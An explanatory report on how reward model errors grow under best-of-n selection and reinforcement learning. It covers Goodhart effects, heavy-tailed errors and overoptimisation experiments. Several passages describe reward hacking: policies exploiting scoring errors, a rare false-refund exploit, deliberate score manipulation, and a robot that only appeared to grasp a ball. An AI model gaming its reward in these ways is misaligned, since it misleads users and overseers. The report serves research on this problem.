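# How reward model errors grow with the number of outputs optimised in deployment

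## Reward models and three ways to count optimised outputs

A reward model is software that takes an AI system's output and returns a number estimating how good people would find it. Developers train such models because nobody has written a formula for a helpful reply, and human graders are too slow and expensive to grade every output. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the set of training methods that made ChatGPT possible.

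A reward model's score stands in for the quality that developers want to measure, and it is sometimes wrong. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and that quality the true reward. An output's reward error is its proxy reward minus its true reward, so a positive error means that the score is too high.

Errors in a reward model's scores do no harm until the scores are used to decide which outputs people receive. More outputs then generally lead to more harm, but "more outputs" can mean three different things, and only two of them make the errors themselves worse.

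### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on pairs of outputs. A language model writes two outputs to the same request, a labeller marks the better one, and the developer stores the request with the preferred and rejected outputs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the price of one human judgement in 2026 at about a dollar or more, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by another AI model.

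The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It reads the request and the output together, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, ties those numbers to the labellers' choices. It gives the probability that a labeller picks output A over output B from the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

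P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, two points give 88%, and four points give 98%. Training starts from more or less arbitrary scores and adjusts the model's weights until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen output scores two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points below, in which case training adjusts the weights much more.

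Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged. The procedure fits scores to labellers' choices and never compares them with the quality of the outputs. When labellers disagree, it is also unclear whose choices the score represents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry score fitted to a mixed group does not recover a neutral human preference. The score is a compromise that depends on which people the developer sampled and how the fitting procedure weights them.

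### Why the score errs

The most obvious cause of reward model error is too little data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size they tested did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many new comparisons did.

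More data does not correct errors that annotators share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistencies are systematic and do not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The effect may differ in size for judgements of helpfulness.

For helpfulness, the best-documented fault is a bias against hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined several public datasets of human comparisons and found that labellers chose texts with phrases like "I'm not sure" about 9% less often than plain ones. They then used an open reward model trained on those data to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Both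 the labellers' choices and the model's scores favoured plain statements over hedged or emphatic ones.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores of 4.03 and −1.86 imply that a labeller would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The real labellers leaned only mildly against hedging. The comparison is loose, since the labelled texts differed in much besides hedging, but it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight human preference into a nearly absolute one.

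Newer reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a standard ranking. All five significantly favoured a wrong answer stated flatly over the same answer with a hedge in front. When the hedge was in front of the correct answer, their accuracy at identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. The tests also showed that some developers had overcorrected for length. They had cleaned their data to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and some of the resulting models now score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

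The remaining cause is distance from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the longer answer happens to be the better one in every labelled pair. The reward model will then give longer answers higher scores, even when they are far longer than any the labellers saw and the extra length adds nothing. Optimising against the score therefore pushes outputs toward the region where the score has the least evidence behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift away from the training data among the main practical problems of preference data, since a trained policy may write responses unlike any in the comparisons.

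True reward is not recorded anywhere, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a substitute. They had this model label 100,000 pairs in place of people, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Because the gold model can score any output with little compute, they could measure the reward error whenever they needed to. They acknowledge that this set-up captures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. For example, if the gold model had picked up a dislike of hedging from human labellers, that dislike would count as part of the true reward.

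### Two ways to use the score

The policy is the model that produces the outputs, and the base policy is that model before anyone optimises it against the score. Best-of-n uses the score without changing the base policy. The system draws n candidate outputs for a single request, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques, with extra computation for each query. Many papers write best-of-N, but this report uses a small n because N is the number of outputs delivered.

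In an example with invented numbers, a customer asks a company's support assistant whether a repair is free. It isn't, but the assistant's documents don't settle the question. Half of the base policy's replies say flatly that the repair is free, and the other half say that they are not sure and offer to check. The reward model overrates confident answers, so the flat reply has a proxy reward of 4 but a true reward of 1, while the hedged reply has a proxy reward and a true reward of 2.

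Under best-of-n, the customer gets a hedged reply only if all n candidates are hedged, which happens with probability (1/2)^n.

| Candidates (n) | Flat replies | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean reward error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.50 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 94% | 3.88 | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.46 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

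The last column shows how far the outputs have moved from those of the base policy. For each possible output, KL divergence takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. With two candidates, the flat reply has gone from 0.5 to 0.75 and the hedged reply from 0.5 to 0.25:

0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

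The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Zero means that nothing has changed.

Apart from the support desk, this example comes from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to correct a common mistake. Much of the literature computes the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 16 that gives 1.84 nats, although with two equally likely replies the true divergence can't exceed 0.69. The paper proves that the formula is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the candidates, which is generally true of long replies. The formula gives about 6 nats for a thousand candidates and about 10 for 60,000.

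The other way to apply the score is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, a fixed weight times the KL divergence, to stop the policy from drifting too far. The penalty limits the drift, but the policy still moves toward outputs the reward model scores highly. For the repair question, the policy that does best on the penalised score has a known form. It gives the flat reply 88% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.5.

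KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that it grows roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. Reinforcement learning needs far more nats to achieve a given change in reward, so 6 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

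### Candidates, updates and deliveries

As n rises, so does the reward error of the selected output. In the table, the error doubles between one candidate and sixteen because each extra draw is another chance for a flat reply to appear and be selected. Real requests have countless possible replies with errors of every size, and the highest-scored candidate tends to be overscored even if the reward model has no consistent bias. This effect is known as the winner's curse. Best-of-n doesn't change the model itself, so if n is set back to 1, the assistant hedges half the time again.

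As training updates against the score accumulate, the policy errs in the same direction on more and more requests. The flat reply no longer has to outscore other candidates, because it is now what the assistant usually writes first. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers. Reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copies with high ratings, whether the answers were good or bad. The researchers also asked language models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. The ratings were spread out before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. Accuracy generally improved in their training runs while confidence became a worse guide to correctness, so a developer who watches only accuracy could miss the problem.

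The number of failures rises with N. If one customer in a thousand asks a question like the one about the repair, and the assistant handles a million requests a month, the base policy sends out about 500 wrong replies with no hedging. Best-of-4 sends out about 940, and the policy trained under the weaker penalty about 980. Many customers will believe these replies. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones only about 10%.

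If traffic grows to ten million requests, those counts rise tenfold and the percentages stay the same. Increasing N alone adds no optimisation, because each reply goes to its own customer whatever its score, rather than competing with other replies. A larger N only means more replies, good or bad, from the same selection and training.

The number of outputs a service generates does not show how strongly it has optimised them. Drawing a million candidates for one request and keeping the best-scored one applies very strong selection, with a KL divergence from the base policy of nearly 13 nats by the usual formula. Sending one unselected reply to each of a million customers also generates a million outputs, but the divergence is zero. A service that draws four candidates for each of a million requests (n = 4) and keeps the best of each four generates four million replies and discards three million.

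The counts can also overlap. A customer who presses "regenerate" until they like an answer is running a small best-of-n by hand, scored by their own taste. Lambert mentions that developers could use such re-rolls as a signal to tune later models, and a company that did so would be turning the outputs counted in N into training data. The optimisation would still come from the customer's choosing and the company's retraining.

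## Why choosing the best-scored of many outputs favours scoring mistakes

In auctions, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize, an effect called the winner's curse. Similarly, in best-of-n, the winning candidate usually wins partly because it is better than the others and partly because the reward model scores it too high.

If scoring errors are independent of quality and rarely extreme, choosing from more outputs still improves the result, though by less than the scores suggest. True reward falls when the errors are larger for some kinds of output than for others, or when extreme errors are too common.

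### Independent, normal errors

Suppose that, for a single request, the true reward T of possible outputs is normally distributed with mean zero, and that the reward model adds an independent error E, also normal with mean zero. The proxy reward is then P = T + E. Best-of-n compares outputs only by P, so we need to know the expected T of an output with a given P.

If T and E have the same variance, symmetry gives the answer. Swapping them leaves P unchanged, so on average each must account for half of it. The general rule is:

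expected T when P = p: p × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

To prove it, call the fraction k. The covariance of T with P and k times the variance of P both equal Var(T), so T − kP has zero covariance with P. Because the variables are normal, T − kP is therefore independent of P. Its average is zero whatever the value of P, so T averages kp when P = p.

Gao and colleagues derive the same identity and call the effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The term "regressional" comes from a 2018 taxonomy of the law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

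When the true reward and the scoring error each have a variance of 1, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. Multiplying these averages by √2 gives the winner's expected proxy reward, of which half is true reward and half is scoring error.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward | Overestimate |
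|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The reward model in this example has no bias, so a single draw has no expected overestimate, and the overestimate comes entirely from choosing the best-scored candidate. The overestimate and the gain in true reward both grow slowly, roughly as the square root of log n. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 multiplies each by only 2.5.

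A noisier reward model shrinks the gain in true reward from choosing the best-scored output, but the gain stays positive. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, only a fifth of the winner's proxy reward is true reward. At n = 100, the proxy reward is then 5.61, the true reward 1.12 and the overestimate 4.49. But k is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected true reward. In this model, raising n wastes more and more computation but never makes the outputs worse on average.

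In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Independent normal errors can't produce that pattern, so the scores must have contained errors of another kind.

### Errors that depend on the kind of output

In the simplest case, true reward falls because the reward model overrates a worse kind of output, as it did with the support assistant's flat replies about the free repair.

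A reward model can also do harm simply because its scores vary more on bad outputs than on good ones, even if it doesn't overrate bad outputs on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study best-of-n on questions with right and wrong answers by comparing the highest-scored right answer with the highest-scored wrong one. They show that if both sets of scores are normally distributed and the wrong answers' scores have the wider spread, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches zero as n grows, even if right answers have the higher average score.

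Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers that score 2, 69% are right. The share drops to 60% at a score of 3, 37% at 4 and 12% at 5. About one answer in 390 scores 4 or more, and about one in 4,300 scores 5 or more. Selection therefore helps with a handful of candidates, when the winner usually scores 2 or 3, but with thousands of candidates the winner scores about 5 and is usually wrong.

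Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by noting that the highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). Setting the two maxima equal gives:

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For the example, the formula gives about 7 candidates. The approximation is crude when n is small, and by direct calculation accuracy drops back to 50% at several dozen candidates. The formula still shows how sensitive this turning point is to the wrong answers' standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1.25 instead of 1.5, the formula gives about 3,000 candidates and the direct calculation gives tens of thousands.

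Yet the two reward models would look almost the same on an ordinary test. Developers usually check a reward model by showing it pairs of outputs, one good and one bad, and counting how often the good one scores higher. The first model in the example would get 71% of pairs right and the second 73%. This pairwise accuracy determines whether going from one output to two helps, but it is of very little use for predicting what happens at n = 1,000.

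*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for true rewards within a fixed range. Suppose the error is normally distributed with mean zero for every output, but its spread depends on the output's true reward. As n grows, the true reward of the selected output approaches the level with the widest spread of errors. If mediocre outputs have the widest spread, best-of-n ends up returning mediocre outputs. If bad outputs have the widest spread, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking a candidate at random.

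A wider spread of errors raises the chance of a very high score far more than a better true reward does, because of the shape of the normal curve. The probability of an error of size s falls off as exp(−s²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Doubling σ divides that exponent by four, whereas a better true reward only reduces the size of the error needed to reach the score.

Gui and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In six settings the errors were widest for the worst outputs, and in four of those settings true reward clearly rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. In the largest fall, true reward dropped below what choosing an output at random would give. One of the failing reward models still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

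### Outputs unlike the training data

Selection also favours extreme outputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Gao and colleagues call the resulting failures extremal Goodhart. Their example is a reward model that learned to prefer longer answers, and they report that optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred a short one. They think extremal Goodhart was the main reason true reward fell in their experiments.

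The taxonomy's two other categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart involves features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores, and selection then returns long answers that are no more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates the score. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their results may not hold for models that can.

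An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows that an unfamiliar input can make a reward model's highest-ranked answers less reliable. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and had the Tulu-3 8B reward model score them in several formats. When the input contained both the question and the answer, selecting from more candidates did no clear harm, even with all 256. When it contained only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

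When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual chat layout, the clear fall disappeared. They conclude that the reward model's need for the question to score an answer can't fully explain the fall, and that the changed layout may be partly to blame. The policy and the answers were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the scoring.

### A rare exploit and the n-fold cap

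The most dangerous outputs may be ones that the base policy almost never writes. Suppose the support assistant has a base probability q = 1/10,000 of promising a full refund that the company doesn't offer, and the reward model scores that reply above all others.

Best-of-n returns the false promise whenever at least one candidate contains it. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − q, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of returning it is therefore:

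1 − (1 − q)^n

If each output has probability q of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of n outputs contains it is about nq, as long as n is much smaller than 1/q. Within that range, the exploit is about a hundred times as likely to appear among a hundred candidates as in a single one.

The next table adds the exploit, a false promise with a true reward of −10, to the model with independent normal errors. For ordinary replies, both variances are still 1.

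| Candidates (n) | True reward without the exploit | Chance of returning the exploit | True reward with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | −5.32 |

At n = 10 the exploit has almost no effect on quality, and a developer could easily miss it. It becomes the main influence on quality somewhere between 100 and 10,000 candidates, because its probability grows in proportion to n while the ordinary gain grows only as the square root of log n.

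Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely. Suppose a single candidate has probability q of being a particular output. Best-of-n can return that output only if it is among the n candidates, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the n individual probabilities, nq.

The proof doesn't depend on the reward model, so the cap holds however bad the scores are. It also holds for any group of outputs, such as all replies that contain a false promise. If the base policy writes a harmful reply once in a billion requests, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a billion. When nq is close to 1, the cap barely limits the probability of a bad output, and if a bad output is already common, even a small increase can do damage.

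Gui and colleagues consider two reward models that behave identically except on the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs. They show that the average true reward under best-of-n can differ between the two by at most nδ times the full range of true reward. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so a good test result with 32 candidates per request may provide no evidence about performance at n = 1,000.

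### When extreme errors are common

Apart from the exploit, the errors so far have been normally distributed, so extreme values have been very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when extreme errors are more common. It mainly studies whether the KL penalty in reinforcement learning limits the damage from reward errors.

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/x³. For any such distribution, they prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily low.

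The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the base policy, except that in a small share of cases it writes outputs with enormous errors. To raise the average error by 10 points, it can write outputs with an error of 1,000 in 1% of cases, or a million in 0.001% of cases. The KL divergence is roughly the share of these cases multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more likely the outputs have become, so it depends on how rare they were under the base policy.

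| How the chance of an error above x falls | KL divergence using errors above 1,000 | KL divergence using errors above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As 1/x³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| As an exponential | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| As a normal curve | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the policy's KL divergence approaches zero as the errors get larger. Under the exponential it levels off at about 10 nats, and under the normal it grows rapidly. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed reward, limiting KL divergence also limits the average reward, and that the possible gain approaches zero as the limit does.

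Under heavy tails, a small KL divergence is no evidence that a policy is safe. In the top row of the table, the policy's average proxy reward has risen by at least 10 points, though more than 99% of its outputs are unchanged. If true reward is light-tailed, such a small shift can't have improved it much. When a policy gets very high proxy reward but no more true reward than the base policy, Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

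The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues point out that with a fixed penalty weight, proxy reward and KL divergence may keep growing, and true reward may grow too. They think catastrophe is more likely when developers hold KL divergence at a target value, because raising the score by making the rare errors more extreme then uses less KL divergence than improving ordinary outputs.

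Kwa and colleagues produced the effect by training a small language model, Pythia 1B, with reinforcement learning. The proxy reward was the score from one reward model, treated as the true reward, plus an artificial heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty towards a target KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. By the end, its outputs were full of them, and the proxy reward had passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the rewards would have prevented this.

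Best-of-n can't reach these policies with a modest number of candidates. In the example with errors above 1,000, the policy raises the probability of the extreme outputs from one in a billion to 1%, a factor of ten million. Best-of-n can raise an output's probability at most n-fold, so it would need at least ten million candidates to do the same. For a family of moderately heavy tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that the average score under best-of-n can grow only as a power of log n, and that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. The paper also recommends replacing KL divergence in training with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily.

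Best-of-n can still become useless if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and let the threshold rise, which is close to what best-of-n does as n grows. If the error is independent of true reward and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the average true reward of these outputs returns to that of the base policy. When a sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. Here that one is nearly always the error, so an output with a very high score usually has ordinary true reward.

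The average true reward instead grows without limit if true reward has no upper bound and the error is independent of it, with a tail that falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

Kwa and colleagues' simulations of best-of-n, with up to 65,536 candidates, fit both results. In most of them, true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the scores were mostly accurate in the ordinary range. With normally distributed errors, true reward kept rising as candidates were added. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it generally rose at first, then began to decline after a hundred to a thousand candidates. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, selection never raised true reward noticeably.

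Gui and colleagues examine the boundary between the two cases, again for true rewards within a fixed range. Best-of-n approaches the best possible output when errors are independent and normal. When errors have exponential tails, it improves and then levels off below the best. Under most heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, though this can happen very slowly. In their simulations with one heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), true reward was still rising at 512 candidates, so a developer who tested only up to that number would see no sign of the eventual decline.

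### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers give more weight to the results on the chat model's texts, because no real base policy generates random tokens.

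Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and the chat model was almost certain never to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence from the chat model of about 13 nats. Catastrophic Goodhart would require a far larger gain with far less divergence.

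This evidence is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the researchers measured the tail of the proxy reward rather than the tail of the error. They argue that a light-tailed proxy reward makes a light-tailed error likely, since otherwise the heavy tails of the error and the true reward would have to cancel out. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

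A larger problem is that the guarantees for light-tailed errors hold only if the error is independent of true reward, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. In their example of how easily the guarantee fails, true reward is normally distributed, and the reward model is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean in either direction. For the remaining, ordinary outputs, it adds a normally distributed error that averages zero. As the score threshold rises, nearly all the outputs above it are ordinary ones with large errors. The paper gives the limit of their average true reward as zero. A direct calculation gives one standard deviation above the mean, the top of the ordinary range, but true reward stops improving in either case.

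Kwa and colleagues suggest that the same dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Light tails rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but not wide errors on bad outputs or a rare exploit. As an alternative explanation, Kwa and colleagues mention that the OpenAI reward models in those earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

Later researchers have examined newer reward models, but mostly with different measures. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data. They had to distort their own reward model's scores to study heavy tails.

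In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the scores separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy" differently, and the finding doesn't contradict their measurements, because a score that can't exceed 1 can't have the kind of tail that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

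Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the shape of the score distribution may be the wrong thing to measure. For example, squaring a set of positive scores stretches the tail but doesn't change which candidate is chosen. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores matters, so a heavy tail is a more direct concern.

Gui and colleagues measured how well reward models rank responses, using public data on 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each prompt. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the average accuracy. The top eighth was less accurate than average in six combinations, all of them in a single programming test. Three of these six reward models lowered the share of correct programs as soon as there was more than one candidate to choose from.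 With 32 candidates, they lowered it by 8 to 17 percentage points.

One of those three was Starling-7B, from the same family as the model whose scores had looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. Across all 65 combinations, the spread of the top scores was somewhat worse than guessing at predicting where limiting n would improve results. Pairwise accuracy predicted those cases well, about as well as the accuracy of the top-ranked responses did.

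## What experiments measured as optimisation increased

When researchers optimise outputs against a reward model, true reward often rises, peaks and then falls. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this pattern closely enough to predict part of it. Researchers have also optimised against other scorers, including maths checkers, software tests and robot simulators. As the number of candidates grew, quality fell in some of these experiments and levelled off or rose slightly in others.

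### The gold-model curves

Gao and colleagues started from a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each, all labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised the policy against each proxy and scored the outputs with the gold model. On their scale, the base policy averages zero and one point is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

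They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence with the usual formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two short equations fitted the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and can vary with the reward model. Under best-of-n, a is the initial gain in true reward per unit of d, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks.

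The best-of-n equation resembles the winner's curse with independent, normal errors, but with an extra loss term, b × d². When n is large, d is roughly the square root of ln n, and true reward under normal errors grows at about that rate. If b were zero, true reward would therefore keep rising with n. The loss term grows in proportion to the KL divergence and eventually exceeds the gain.

True reward peaks where the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates to reach.

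| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, true reward is about the same with 60,000 candidates as with four. It stays within 5% of its maximum from about 30 candidates to 1,000, but the best number of candidates depends strongly on b. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 raises that number to about 1,400, although the maximum true reward rises by only 25%.

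Gao and colleagues found the equations by trying different forms, not by deriving them from a theory, so the main evidence for them is how well they predict new results. The researchers chose the best-of-n equation using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the equation predicted the new results accurately.

They also fitted the reinforcement learning equation to the early part of each run and compared the fit with the rest of the run, but don't claim to have chosen the equation's form in advance. The equation probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Under it, true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n, true reward falls back to zero at twice the peak distance.

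The researchers couldn't find a satisfactory equation for the proxy reward. It kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d, while true reward fell. A developer who saw only the proxy reward couldn't tell that true reward had peaked.

### Model size, penalties and the two methods

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, with b falling smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters increased. More training comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular.

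The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same small reward model. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from optimisation. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, which for best-of-n means almost the same number of candidates. The gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same, though a larger policy might be expected to exploit the errors sooner. The result also held with a much larger reward model, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

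In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but didn't improve true reward at any given divergence. Stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same true reward. Penalised runs also had a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, so their scores were more misleading. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

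Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so the study also compared the methods at equal proxy reward, where their curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger reward error at first but later reached a higher peak in true reward than best-of-n.

### What the gold model cannot judge

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, but results for a single question can be erratic. Gao and colleagues give the answers that a reward model with 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

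| Candidates (n) | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model gave the pothole a higher score. The gold scores therefore rated the answer chosen from 30,000 candidates above the one chosen from ten, while a person who knew the riddle would have preferred the one chosen from ten. One riddle is little evidence about the average curve, but it shows that the gold model also makes mistakes, which the experiment counts as true reward.

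The gold model and the proxies are language models of the same family, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might prevent the results from carrying over to real settings. If both models overrate the same outputs, the gold score can keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. The curves would then be too optimistic, with the peak appearing too late.

The gold model was also more consistent than human labellers, because it always marked the output with the higher gold score as better. Human labellers can choose outputs that only look right, a kind of failure that the gold-model set-up can't detect. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

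The curves are therefore better evidence for the general shape of overoptimisation than for the number of candidates at which people would see quality fall. The researchers also saw similar-looking curves when a model answered questions by browsing the web, but they didn't test either set against fresh human judgements.

### Maths problems with known answers

Maths problems don't need a gold model, because an answer key shows which final answers are right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a worked solution is correct. They generated 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level problems, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier on these labels instead of on preferences. For a new problem, their system used best-of-n with the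 verifier as the scorer.

With 6-billion-parameter models, performance improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Some of the training labels may have contributed, since a solution with faulty reasoning but the right final answer counted as correct. The researchers measured the fall against an answer key, so it can't be a side effect of using one reward model to judge another.

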